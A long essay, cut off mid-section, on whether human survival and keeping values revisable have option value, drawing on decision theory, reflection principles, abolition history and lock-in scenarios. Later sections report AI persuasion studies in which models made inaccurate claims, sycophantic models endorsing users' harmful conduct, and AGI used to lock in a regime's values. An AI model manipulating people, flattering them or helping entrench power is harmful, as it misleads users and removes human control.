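The commenter expects that even thoughtful, human-controlled futures could be terrible. People might accept suffering on an enormous scale for greater benefits elsewhere, endorse harsh retribution, or punish anyone with unorthodox opinions. Gloor's example is a vast population in which 99 percent live very well and 1 percent suffer greatly. Many people would judge that future very good even after long reflection, while others would think it a disaster. The commenter compares a long reflection by such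 people to one by AI systems that aim only to fill the universe with paperclips and are deciding whether to make them green or blue.

This goes further than Rozendal, who assumes that a wise and capable humanity would bring about a good future. It is closer to the earlier problem of successors with other aims. One reply is that people should sometimes defer to others. If most of humanity disagreed with her after centuries of honest reflection, she would have some reason to suspect that she was wrong. This reply holds only if the others started with concerns she recognizes and good arguments shaped their reflection, so it gives her no reason to defer to the paperclip makers, however long they had reflected.

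Differences in aims also matter less if later people are much more capable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine someone who cares only about X, while her descendants care equally about X, Y and Z. The descendants may still produce more X than she could, because they know so much more. But if she thinks Y is terrible, their greater ability makes things worse. The worth of humanity's options depends on a person's values, and someone with unusual values has less reason to preserve those options than someone whose values most people share.

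### What is left of the option

Gloor himself gives three reasons to think that survival has some option value. First, even a civilization that had reflected for a long time would still face some risk of causing great suffering, and people could then reduce that risk. Second, our descendants will know more about the world. They might discover, for example, that failing to act would allow more suffering than he now expects, which would make a universe without humanity worse than it looks. Third, the views people eventually adopt may be correlated with how the future goes. If humanity comes to think that creating happiness matters a great deal, it will probably create a lot of it. Futures in which that view wins are then worth more, by that view's own standards, than an undecided person would estimate today.

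He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. Option value can't make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who finds the views that favor a large future only slightly plausible, but it matters a lot to someone who finds them fairly plausible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar distinction. The option is worth a lot if a person is unsure about the future mainly because she is unsure which moral view is right, and she trusts later people to find out, but it is worth nothing if she is unsure because later people may not be altruistic.

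Other readers thought the 2023 post claimed too much. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked for a title that mentioned extinction, arguing that people would otherwise remember the post as showing that increasing option value doesn't work in general. This complaint is fair, because the objection is only that survival isn't enough, since it ensures only that somebody will be there to choose. The objection doesn't count against measures that make people in bad futures more able or more willing to change course. In the worked example, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of bad futures that people correct is worth 5.

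Gloor recommends several measures of this kind. He wants early AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or turn them off, so that people have more time to notice flaws. He also advises against trying to specify human values completely in those systems, partly because he fears people will build in a definition of suffering that leaves out beings they would have come to care about after more thought, such as simple digital minds. Although Gloor criticizes option value as a reason to prevent extinction, he wants the values of AI systems to stay open to correction for much the same reason that others invoke option value.

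### Bad values that nobody wants to revise

It matters more now whether the objection also applies to value lock-in. According to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, people who try to improve the very distant future used to focus on events that would kill everyone, and now more often worry about risks such as extreme concentration of power. The 2023 post had discussed the option value argument that if people can avoid the lesser lock-ins in the near term, their descendants will be able to coordinate against the worst outcomes. A commenter thought that preventing undesirable lock-ins was good however the future was likely to go, but the writer replied that a bad lock-in could prevent something worse.

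Preventing lock-in does more to preserve the ability to change course than preventing extinction, because humanity can survive and still be unable to change anything, for example under a permanent dictatorship. In Rozendal's terms, avoiding lock-in gives people much of the ability to change course but none of the motivation to do so.

There is good reason to fear that the motivation will be missing, because people who are certain of their values have no use for an option to revise them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and lists moral certainty among the features shared by history's most destructive ideologies. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus argues that some people's values may be incompatible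 with an excellent future even after idealized reflection. In *David Althaus's shortform*, he thinks it plausible that some fanatics will regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil and will use advanced AI to make the world fit those beliefs. He also recalls an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a believer who builds an AI to promote a religion rather than to help question it.

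Dai thinks that the vast majority of people lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. If so, many well-intentioned people, not just fanatics, would fail to recognize a bad outlook as bad, and leaving them free to revise it would do less good than one might hope.

But a society's values can change even if the people with the worst values never change their minds. Hitler never did, and other countries had to defeat Germany before Germans could build a different society. Mao kept his main convictions until he died in 1976, and his successors abandoned much of his program within a few years. Ending a civilization or keeping everyone out of space requires almost universal cooperation, whereas a new outlook can begin with dissidents, foreigners or children and then spread. The objection is therefore weaker against keeping values open to change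 than against survival, as long as outsiders and later generations still have some power.

Value lock-in would take that power away, and the people most likely to attempt it are the least likely to revise their views. Suppose that in each generation a bad outlook has a 20 percent chance of giving way and a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. It will then eventually give way in 80 percent of cases, and the option in the worked example is worth 40, if we ignore the harm done in the meantime. If the chances are reversed, it gives way in only 20 percent of cases and the option is worth 10. The option is therefore worth far more if something stops fanatics from locking in their values.

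These figures leave out the chance that people will abandon good values. That chance matters little in the argument about extinction, because few people living in a good world would choose to end it. Good values are much easier to lose, since people can give them up gradually without anyone deciding to. Suppose people eventually correct 80 percent of the bad futures but abandon good values in half of the good ones, which reduces the value of those futures to 0. The option is then worth 40 − 20 = 20. If they abandon good values in every good future, the option is worth nothing, even though they correct most of the bad ones.

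## Whether later changes of value are learning or drift

Some future changes of value will be moral learning, and others will be value drift, meaning that their causes give people judging them today no reason to accept them as corrections. The option to revise values is worth having, by the standards of the people who make sacrifices to keep it, only if enough of the change is learning. Decision theorists have a theorem on when later knowledge improves a choice, and a test for whether an expected change of mind counts as learning. Both were designed for beliefs, and how far they apply to values is disputed.

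### Free information and the person who uses it

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free information before choosing never lowers a rational person's expected utility. He was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which was why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

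The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets it out in a convenient form. A person can choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, either now or after learning which of several findings E₁, E₂ and so on is true. P(Eₖ) is the probability of a finding, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of an act given that finding. The two plans are then worth:

- Choose now: max over j of Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)
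- Look first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) · [max over j of EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)]

Looking first can't be worth less than acting without looking, because picking the best act for each finding is at least as good as picking one act for all of them. This is also why Vˡ(0) couldn't be smaller than Vᵖ(0) for the valley.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income after tax. Choosing the best tax regime for each state can't do worse than applying one regime to the whole country. In another of their examples, a bettor stands to win or lose a dollar on a horse, and a tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. The bettor gives the horse a 70 percent chance of winning if the tip is favorable and 20 percent if it isn't. She loses 10 cents on average if she bets at once, but gains 20 cents on average if she hears the tip first and bets only when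 it is favorable, even though the tipster will often be wrong.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the information is free and doesn't change what the acts are worth. Schwarz mentions a reader who, before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, learns who the novel's villain is, which spoils the novel. Wheeler holds that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden drawback of learning like this one.

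The person also has to update by conditionalization, which means that her new confidence in a claim equals her old confidence in it given the evidence. Ahmed and Salow argue that even this may not be enough. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A viewer can only tell where the hand is to within one position either way. If it is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes 67 percent confident that the number is even, which is false. If it is at 52, she becomes 67 percent confident that the number is odd, which is also false. If she can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar when the number is even, or one at the same price that pays a dollar when it is odd, she will buy the losing ticket every time she looks. The example depends on the disputed claim that people can't always tell exactly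 what evidence they have received. If it works, honest observation can systematically mislead someone about a particular question.

The most important assumption here is that the person who has looked will choose by the same utilities as the person who decided to look. Schwarz makes this explicit in his reworked version of the proof, where basic desires don't change. Suppose the official who picks the tax regime for each state wants to maximize revenue instead of citizens' incomes. Tailoring the regime to each state could then leave people poorer in every state than a single regime chosen for their benefit. The act chosen after each finding would no longer be the best by the original standard, and the proof's inequality would fail.

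Good's theorem fully supports waiting when a civilization will learn more facts and judge them by its current values. It extends to changes in those values only if we treat the changes as evidence about what was worth wanting all along.

### A test for expected learning

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, called reflection, that connects what people believe now with what they expect to believe later. If P₁ is a person's present degree of belief and P₂ her degree of belief at some later time, then for any claim A:

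P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

Supposing she will later be 70 percent confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70 percent confident now. If she thinks it equally likely that she will end up at 60 or 70 percent, she should now be at 65. Her present confidence should equal the average of the levels she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

This holds automatically for someone who is sure that she will conditionalize on true evidence and nothing else. The evidence might raise or lower her confidence, but the possible changes, weighted by their probability, have to balance, because otherwise she would already have a reason to change her confidence. For example, someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim and about to learn whether it is true has a 90 percent chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 10 percent chance of having to give the claim up.

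Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a weaker version, which only requires a present opinion to lie within the range of opinions one might later hold. In his example, something is clearly wrong with a weather forecaster's evening forecasts, because he gives a 50 percent chance of rain even though, by his own manual, any data that could arrive overnight would bring the morning forecast below 20 percent.

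But sometimes a person can foresee a change of belief and has no reason to adopt the new belief now. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who has just taken psilocybin and knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. Because the drug will cause that belief, having it will be no evidence about where he is, and he shouldn't start believing it now. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, therefore argues that people should obey the principle only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on veridical evidence.

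Reflection creates a problem for the many advocates of open values who expect their descendants to care much more about animals than people do today. If that change will be learning, they should already care about animals as much as they expect their descendants to on average. If they aren't willing to, they need to explain what will have gone wrong with their descendants. They can't consistently expect a change in a known direction, call it progress, and leave their own view where it is. The case for keeping values open is therefore strongest on questions where they expect to learn a great deal but can't predict which way their views will change.

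### Wanting what one will later want

Van Fraassen also applied the idea to values. A boy called Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He is willing to sell three marbles for one block today, and next year he will be willing to pay nine blocks to get them back. He would then have the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, and he can foresee this. He can avoid such losses only if his present valuation lies within the range of his possible later ones. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer thought that arguments of this kind were a good foundation, because they depend on a possibly oversimplified model of choice.

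Frank Arntzenius proposed a principle for desires that parallels reflection for beliefs. On this principle, how much a person wants something now should equal the average of how much she expects to want it later. Schwarz's earlier blog post *Desire Reflection* gives a counterexample. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With it she has an even chance of winning $1,000, and without it she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning through a clerical error. She should obviously buy it. Later she forgets whether she bought it and learns only whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy it. If she won, she would then have $1,000 instead of $999, and if she didn't win, she would have saved a dollar. She can be certain in advance that she will hope this, and she should still buy the ticket.

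Mary's later self shares her values and knows more than she does, but treats the result as fixed, even though the purchase affects it. The same could happen between generations. People who have always lived in peace may wish their grandparents had spent less on securing it, and the grandparents could foresee this and still be right to spend the money. So predicting that later people will disapprove of a choice is not enough to show that the choice is a mistake, even if those people are well informed and well meaning.

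Schwarz keeps a conditional version of desire reflection, on which A, together with the fact that one will later want A to degree x, is desirable now to degree x. This follows from reflection for beliefs, but only if the later desire is a response to evidence and not the result of, say, a knock on the head. Since the principle applies only to changes that respond to evidence, it can't be used to find out whether a coming change will be one of them.

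Pettigrew considers a view, which he calls objectivist, on which all changes of value would be responses of this kind. On this view, there is one true measure of how good things are, and a person's values are her best estimate of it, so she can treat her later values as she treats her later beliefs. Pettigrew proves that if reflection holds, and if her opinions about what is good are independent of her opinions about which state the world is in, her present valuation of an act equals the average of the valuations she expects to make later.

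His example is Effie, who is 20 and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks there is an even chance that a soldier's life is worth 9 and an even chance that it is worth 1, so on average it is worth 5 to her. By 30 she will be 90 percent confident one way or the other. Soldiering will then seem to her to be worth either 8.2 or 1.8, with equal chances, so the average is still 5.

A small change to the example shows how the difference between learning and drift affects the value of waiting. Suppose civilian life is certain to be worth 6, and Effie can delay her decision until she is 30. If she chooses now, she should stay a civilian and get 6. If she will learn something over the next ten years, she will enlist in the half of cases where soldiering has come to look good, and waiting is worth 7.1. But suppose her later conviction will depend on which friends she happens to make rather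 than on the merits of army life. She will still enlist half the time, but by her present estimate enlisting will then be worth only 5, so waiting is worth 5.5.

| What changes Effie's mind | Decide now | Wait until 30 | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about army life | 6.0 | 7.1 | +1.1 |
| Influences unrelated to its merits | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

If she doesn't know whether the change will be learning or drift, she should wait only if the chance of learning is above about 31 percent. That threshold is specific to this example, but whether to wait depends on the chance of learning in other cases too. She can't work out that chance from how she will feel at 30, because she will be equally sure in either case that she has seen the truth about the army.

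### Changes that are neither mistakes nor discoveries

Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. On the objectivist view, he expects his opinion about what is valuable to change in a known direction, so he violates reflection. Most people would suspect that his later opinion will be less rational than his present one, and if so, he should sign. His partner Franklin is choosing between health charities, which he favors now, and educational charities, which he knows he will favor later. Franklin thinks both preferences are reasonable, and that he will move from one to the other reasonably, without learning anything that settles the matter.

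Beliefs can change like this too. Pettigrew imagines that the evidence permits any confidence between 44 and 47 percent that the stock market will crash, and that someone moves from 45 to 46 percent over two hours without learning anything new. Neither opinion is better informed. If some future changes of value are like Franklin's, a civilization that waits for them gives something up without gaining better judgment, even though nobody has been manipulated or corrupted.

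Pettigrew argues that when a person can't simply defer to a belief she will hold later, the weight she gives it should depend on how well it indicates the truth. He uses an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people with the same evidence judge a series of claims. Each time, nine of them are right and one, unpredictably, is wrong. If one of the ten judges a claim true, she should be 90 percent confident in it. If she then asks one of the others at random and that person disagrees, her confidence should drop to 50 percent. If that person agrees, she should become certain, because only one person is wrong each time. The example works the same way if the nine others are her own future selves.

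An objectivist can treat a later generation's change of mind about, say, punishment as evidence about punishment to the extent that people who change their minds in that generation's circumstances tend to be right. We have to estimate how reliable such changes are from how moral views have changed in the past, because no formula gives this.

Pettigrew himself rejects objectivism as implausibly strong. He thinks most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but objectivism also requires an exact fact about how much better self-direction is than conformity, or particle physics than playing in a band. Without such facts, values differ from beliefs in an important way. People who hold different beliefs are all aiming at the truth, so someone deciding for a group can use everyone's opinions as evidence and act on the conclusion without giving anyone grounds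 for complaint. But people with different values may have no common aim, so if the person deciding uses only her own values, she treats the others unfairly, even if she has listened to them carefully.

His solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and to choose by a weighted average of what they value. The weights depend partly on how closely each self is connected to the present one. On this account, a later change of value can matter even if it corrects nothing, because the later self's interests count. That fits the argument from uncertain preferences better than the argument from moral learning. The account helps little with very distant generations, because the connections that justify the weights weaken.

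### Being glad afterwards

People often judge a change by whether those who went through it are glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, Harman (2009) looks at when this works. She was once deciding whether to work on a paper or see a movie, realized she would be glad the next day if she worked, and worked. She thinks such reasoning depends on something like the principle that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate it.

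Harman rejects the principle. A girl of 14 who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad that he exists. That preference will be reasonable and will rest on no false information. But it gives her no reason to have a baby at 14, when waiting would make her life go much better. What she can reasonably prefer will change because she will by then love a particular person, who doesn't exist yet. If she waits and has a different child at 25, she will be glad of that too, so the same reasoning would support both choices.

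Harman applies the argument to parents who choose not to cure a baby's deafness and are later glad of their choice, because they love the adult their child has become. This example relies partly on her view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute. Pettigrew also disagrees with her reading of the literature on disability. The argument doesn't need this example, since the example of the 14-year-old is enough to support it.

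Whole societies form attachments in the same way. Almost anyone alive in 500 years will love people, places and customs that would not have existed if history had gone differently, and will be glad that it went as it did. They would be just as glad if the changes had come from a conquest whose harm everyone had forgotten as from a century of careful moral argument. Approval by the people a change produces is therefore weak evidence that the change was a correction. If a one-time replacement left AI systems with fixed values governing the world, their approval of the handover would likewise be no evidence that it had been a good idea.

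Pettigrew thinks this reasoning relies on the wrong comparison. A person should compare how well off each choice would leave her by the values she would then have, not whether she would prefer the course she chose to the alternative. He imagines a diner choosing between two pills, each served with a dessert. The first pill comes with lemon sorbet and makes her love sorbet, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second comes with the ice cream and makes her hate sorbet, but hate the ice cream slightly less. She should take the first, although she will prefer the ice cream either way.

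That seems right for desserts. But if all that counts is the match between people's wants and their circumstances, it would be best to change the wants. *The Desire Machine* describes a device that makes people desire whatever actually happens. Everyone comes out satisfied, loses any motivation to change anything, and falls into what the paper calls "a pitiable lethargy". The device is the best treatment possible if we judge it by the desires people have afterwards, but judging by the desires they had before would make nearly every change look bad, including ordinary ones such as children giving up wanting to be astronauts.

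The paper rejects coherence as a way to separate good changes of desire from bad ones. On the coherence view, people should change their desires only in ways that make them fit together better, as scientists adjust a theory. But an adult's desires are too different from a five-year-old's to be a tidier version of them, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. The paper concludes that some things must be more fitting to desire than others, whatever anyone happens to want. This brings back a standard of correctness, though it need not be the same for everybody. Someone who rejects any such standard will find it hard to explain what is wrong with the machine.

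### Who could call it a correction

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have the simplest account. A change of values is a correction if it brings people closer to the truth, even if they would have hated the idea beforehand. Realists can use Good's theorem and reflection almost unchanged, with moral facts among what people may learn. They still need some reason to think that moral opinion tracks those facts, because otherwise waiting would not help people learn them.

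Others tie value to idealized reflection. They think a person is wrong about her values if she would give them up after becoming wiser and better informed. Gloor takes up this position in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He imagines a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser and unlimited time. The occupant can talk to simulated historical figures, or run copies of herself that read the same philosophers in a different order. She leaves when she has written down what she values.

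Gloor doubts that the values the person reflecting writes down existed before she began. She has to decide how to run the process before it can guide her, and each decision may affect the result. Years alone could distort her judgment, but company would expose her to other people's opinions and make her want to impress them. Even an adviser designed to be neutral has to choose how to phrase things, and the wording could influence her. Since the world outside is on pause, she may also never feel the urgency that leads people to devote their lives to a cause. If she would leave with very different values each time the process was run, Gloor calls her values "under-defined", and reflection has no single answer to find. He thinks values can be under-defined to different degrees.

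This weakens the case for waiting but doesn't defeat it. Where all the runs would agree, such as in condemning some cruelty she now overlooks, reflection at the house by the lake can correct her just as a realist would hope. Where they would differ, she gets one of several acceptable answers, and she could have picked one at the start. Gloor concludes that no particular degree of openness to reflection is right for everyone.

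The results of reflection may vary more between people than within one person. In the 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If there is no moral truth independent of people's attitudes, they see little reason to expect people who start from different attitudes to reach the same view. If there is such a truth, people may find it alien and decline to follow it. MacAskill had earlier hoped that people with very different values could all support a long reflection because each expects to be proved right. But they can't all be proved right, and if their reflections diverge, most will get a result that their own reflection would have rejected. In the delegation model, that difference counts as bias, even if everybody has reasoned perfectly.

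Some people accept neither moral truth nor the authority of idealized reflection. Pettigrew raises their doubt when he asks by which standard, the old values or the new, reflection could improve values that are already consistent. But these people can still recognize some corrections. Someone who thinks that pain is bad and that fish can't feel it will change how she treats fish, and what she thinks of fishing, if biologists show that fish can feel pain. A historian might well call this a change of values, but she still judges pain by the same standard. Good's theorem covers that case exactly. She can also correct inconsistencies that bother her, and welcome a new outlook that she recognizes as a form of something she already cares about. Beyond that, she has no reason to give anything up to keep her successors free to revise their values, unless she wants them to have what they want.

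How much future change all these views would count as learning therefore depends on how much of it comes from facts and arguments, and that is partly an empirical question.

### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

In the mid-eighteenth century, few people in Britain thought the slave trade should or could be abolished. Campaigners formed a national committee against it in 1787, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with around 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The act provided £20 million in compensation for slave owners and none for the people they had enslaved.

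Historians have argued about the causes of abolition for most of a century. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams linked it to the economic decline of the West Indian colonies and the rise of industrial interests that no longer needed them. If he was right, people's moral views changed with their economic interests. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving and valuable to Britain when Parliament acted, so abolition went against the country's economic interest. Many later historians have accepted much of Drescher's case on this point but still debate the broader role of economic change.

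Arguments against slavery did not win on their own. Christopher Leslie Brown points out in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disapproved of slavery long before anyone organized against it. He thinks the American Revolution turned this disapproval into a movement. The war led Britons and Americans to accuse each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and defeat left many Britons eager to show that their empire deserved respect. Opposing the slave trade became a way to prove moral worth. Brown treats the movement as a contingent result of these circumstances. Historians also stress the resistance of enslaved people themselves, above all the revolution in Saint-Domingue that began in 1791 and the Jamaican uprising of 1831–32, which made slavery look dangerous and costly to maintain.

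Some of these causes pass the test for moral learning. Thomas Clarkson collected testimony from sailors, and Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789. A Briton of 1750 who learned what they reported would have had a good reason to change his mind, whereas the wish to look better than the Americans would not have given him one. The two kinds of cause worked together, since national pride led people to attend to evidence they had been able to ignore for generations.

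Britain's abolition of slavery, the most admired example of moral progress, gives advocates of open values only moderate support. Good arguments against slavery won while the choice was still open, but they had been available for a long time and became effective for reasons that had little to do with their quality. Similar forces can spread a bad idea, and racial attitudes in Britain hardened in the decades after emancipation. One case also can't show how often people who change their minds are right, especially since everyone who judges it today has inherited the winning side's values.

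### Persuasion by AI systems

Conversations with AI systems are a new cause of changes of opinion, and researchers can test their effects directly. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest such experiments, published in 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more effective, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27 percent more effective. The most persuasive setup moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

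The models persuaded mostly by supplying large amounts of information, which looks like learning to the user. But the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setup about 30 percent of the factual claims were inaccurate. Under Briggs's condition, people who expect to be persuaded this way need not defer to their later opinions, because the evidence they will respond to isn't reliably true. The issues were political, and the study didn't test whether people's deeper moral commitments changed or became more alike. Still, a system used by a billion people could push many of them in the same direction even if no one locked in any values.

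*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, deals more directly with everyday morality. Across the 11 models tested, AI endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

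## Whether a civilization can stay uncommitted

Moral learning takes time, and an option to revise values is worth little if it expires before anyone has learned enough to use it. MacAskill imagined 300 years of research in his thesis and 10,000 years for the long reflection. The option lasts only if nobody fixes the world's values during that time, deliberately or by accident.

A simple model treats lock-in as an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. If an open civilization has a constant probability h of lock-in each year, its chance of still being open after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, it has a 37 percent chance of staying open for a century. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 90 percent for a century but only 37 percent for a millennium. To have at least an even chance of staying open through 10,000 years of reflection, a civilization would need a yearly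 probability of lock-in no higher than about 1 in 14,000.

Any constant yearly probability of lock-in above zero makes lock-in certain eventually. If the probability varies and is hₖ in year k, the chance of staying open for n years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), this product is at most e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)). The chance of staying open therefore shrinks to zero if the sum of the yearly probabilities grows without limit.

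If the sum is finite, and no single year makes lock-in certain, openness can last forever. From some year onward, the remaining probabilities must add up to some number r below 1. The chance of lock-in in any of those years can't exceed r, so a civilization that reaches that point has at least a 1 − r chance of never being locked in. The yearly probability therefore has to fall, and fall fast enough:

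| Yearly probability of lock-in | Open after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent every year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/100, then 1/101, 1/102 and so on | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 percent, halving every century | 37% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1/10², then 1/11², 1/12² and so on | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

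If the yearly probability of lock-in is 1/100, then 1/101, and so on, it falls every year, but lock-in is still certain eventually. If the probability is instead 1/10², then 1/11², and so on, it also starts at 1 percent, but it falls to a quarter of that after ten years and a hundredth after ninety.

Whoever ends a civilization's openness chooses its values, and those values may be worse than the ones available today. Suppose the government in the valley example could lose the valley to a rival while it waited, and would then get nothing. Waiting was worth 7.8 and developing at once was worth 7.0, so the government should wait only if it has a better than 90 percent chance of keeping control. If the yearly risk of losing the valley is 0.1 percent, waiting is the better choice only if the information arrives within about 108 years. If the risk is 1 percent, the limit is about 11 years. Someone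 who thinks a bad lock-in is likely soon therefore has a reason to commit to good values first.

### How values could become permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the yearly probability of lock-in may not be close to zero, even though values have changed throughout history. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. He thinks the main causes of past change may end soon. Rulers die, they can't choose the next generation's values, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. New technology could remove each of these limits.

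The best-known route to lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In their scenario, one government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It gives this system authority over police and military robots, and stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. Other AI systems that help with enforcement will learn and change over the years, so the dominant power reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that they have kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the US Constitution. A system of this kind would prevent anyone from reading new ideas into old words,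 as German judges could. Two rival powers could bind themselves in the same way by treaty, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would enforce.

People could also keep their values in power by never dying. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind, or trains an AI that closely imitates him, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Another way is to design new minds. A dictator would not need to surveil subjects who had been designed to approve of him.

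A free society could also lock in its values through the way it designs new minds. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents and companies give every new mind the morality of the day, society loses that source of progress. People may also be able to edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and others might feel social pressure to prove their loyalty in a similar way.

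Early space settlement could make values permanent without anyone intending it. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi think star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. Attackers would have to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, whoever claimed the stars first could hold them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy, so settlement could start soon after AGI arrives. The resulting civilizations might have very different values, and some might stay open to change, but nobody could alter how much of the universe each one controlled.

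MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They don't give a yearly probability, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate one. But the question may become practical soon. When MacAskill wrote in 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 percent.

### Lock-in escape velocity

The point of no return could come before any of this technology exists, through a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only 10 years. They could use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, and those 20 to secure 40 more.

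A regime can last forever only if its chance of ending falls fast enough over time, and the same is true of openness. Suppose the leaders have a 20 percent chance of losing power in the first 10 years, a 10 percent chance in the next 20, a 5 percent chance in the next 40, and so on. These chances add up to only 40 percent, and the regime has about a 65 percent chance of never falling. If the chance stayed at 20 percent for each period, the regime would certainly fall eventually.

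Entrenchment can spread to more values as well as last longer. MacAskill imagines a world that commits only to some minimal moral norms and then slides into a much fuller lock-in. This is a problem for plans to fix a few basic protections and leave everything else free, because the people enforcing the minimum may find reasons to raise it.

He also expects most people who gain power to try to keep it, because power helps them promote whatever they value and giving it up may let in someone they consider worse. A liberal democrat doesn't want to risk a fascist takeover, for example, and a fascist has the same worry about liberals and communists. Attempts to eliminate rivals have sometimes worked even without advanced technology. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared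 from Europe.

MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be within reach. If the United States leads in AI and builds AI-enforced institutions on its liberal ideals, the people who wrote its constitution in 1787 may have shaped the far future.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as the point when the outcome is largely settled, because the many values that might have ended up governing the powerful have narrowed to a much smaller set. A society may pass this point long before anyone notices, while its laws and customs are still visibly changing. The yearly probability of lock-in should therefore be the probability of passing this point.

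### When people and AI models learn from each other

Values could also narrow through feedback between people and language models, without a conqueror or a constitution. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn again from the people they have influenced.

In their mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and also hears the adviser's estimate, which pools everybody's opinions. People mistake this for independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the adviser themselves, so they count their own views twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. Confidence that goes once around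 the loop comes back multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this value is more than 1, confidence in early errors grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements accumulates only at a steady rate. The group is then certain to settle on a false answer, whereas it finds the truth if the value is 1 or below. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make the error permanent.

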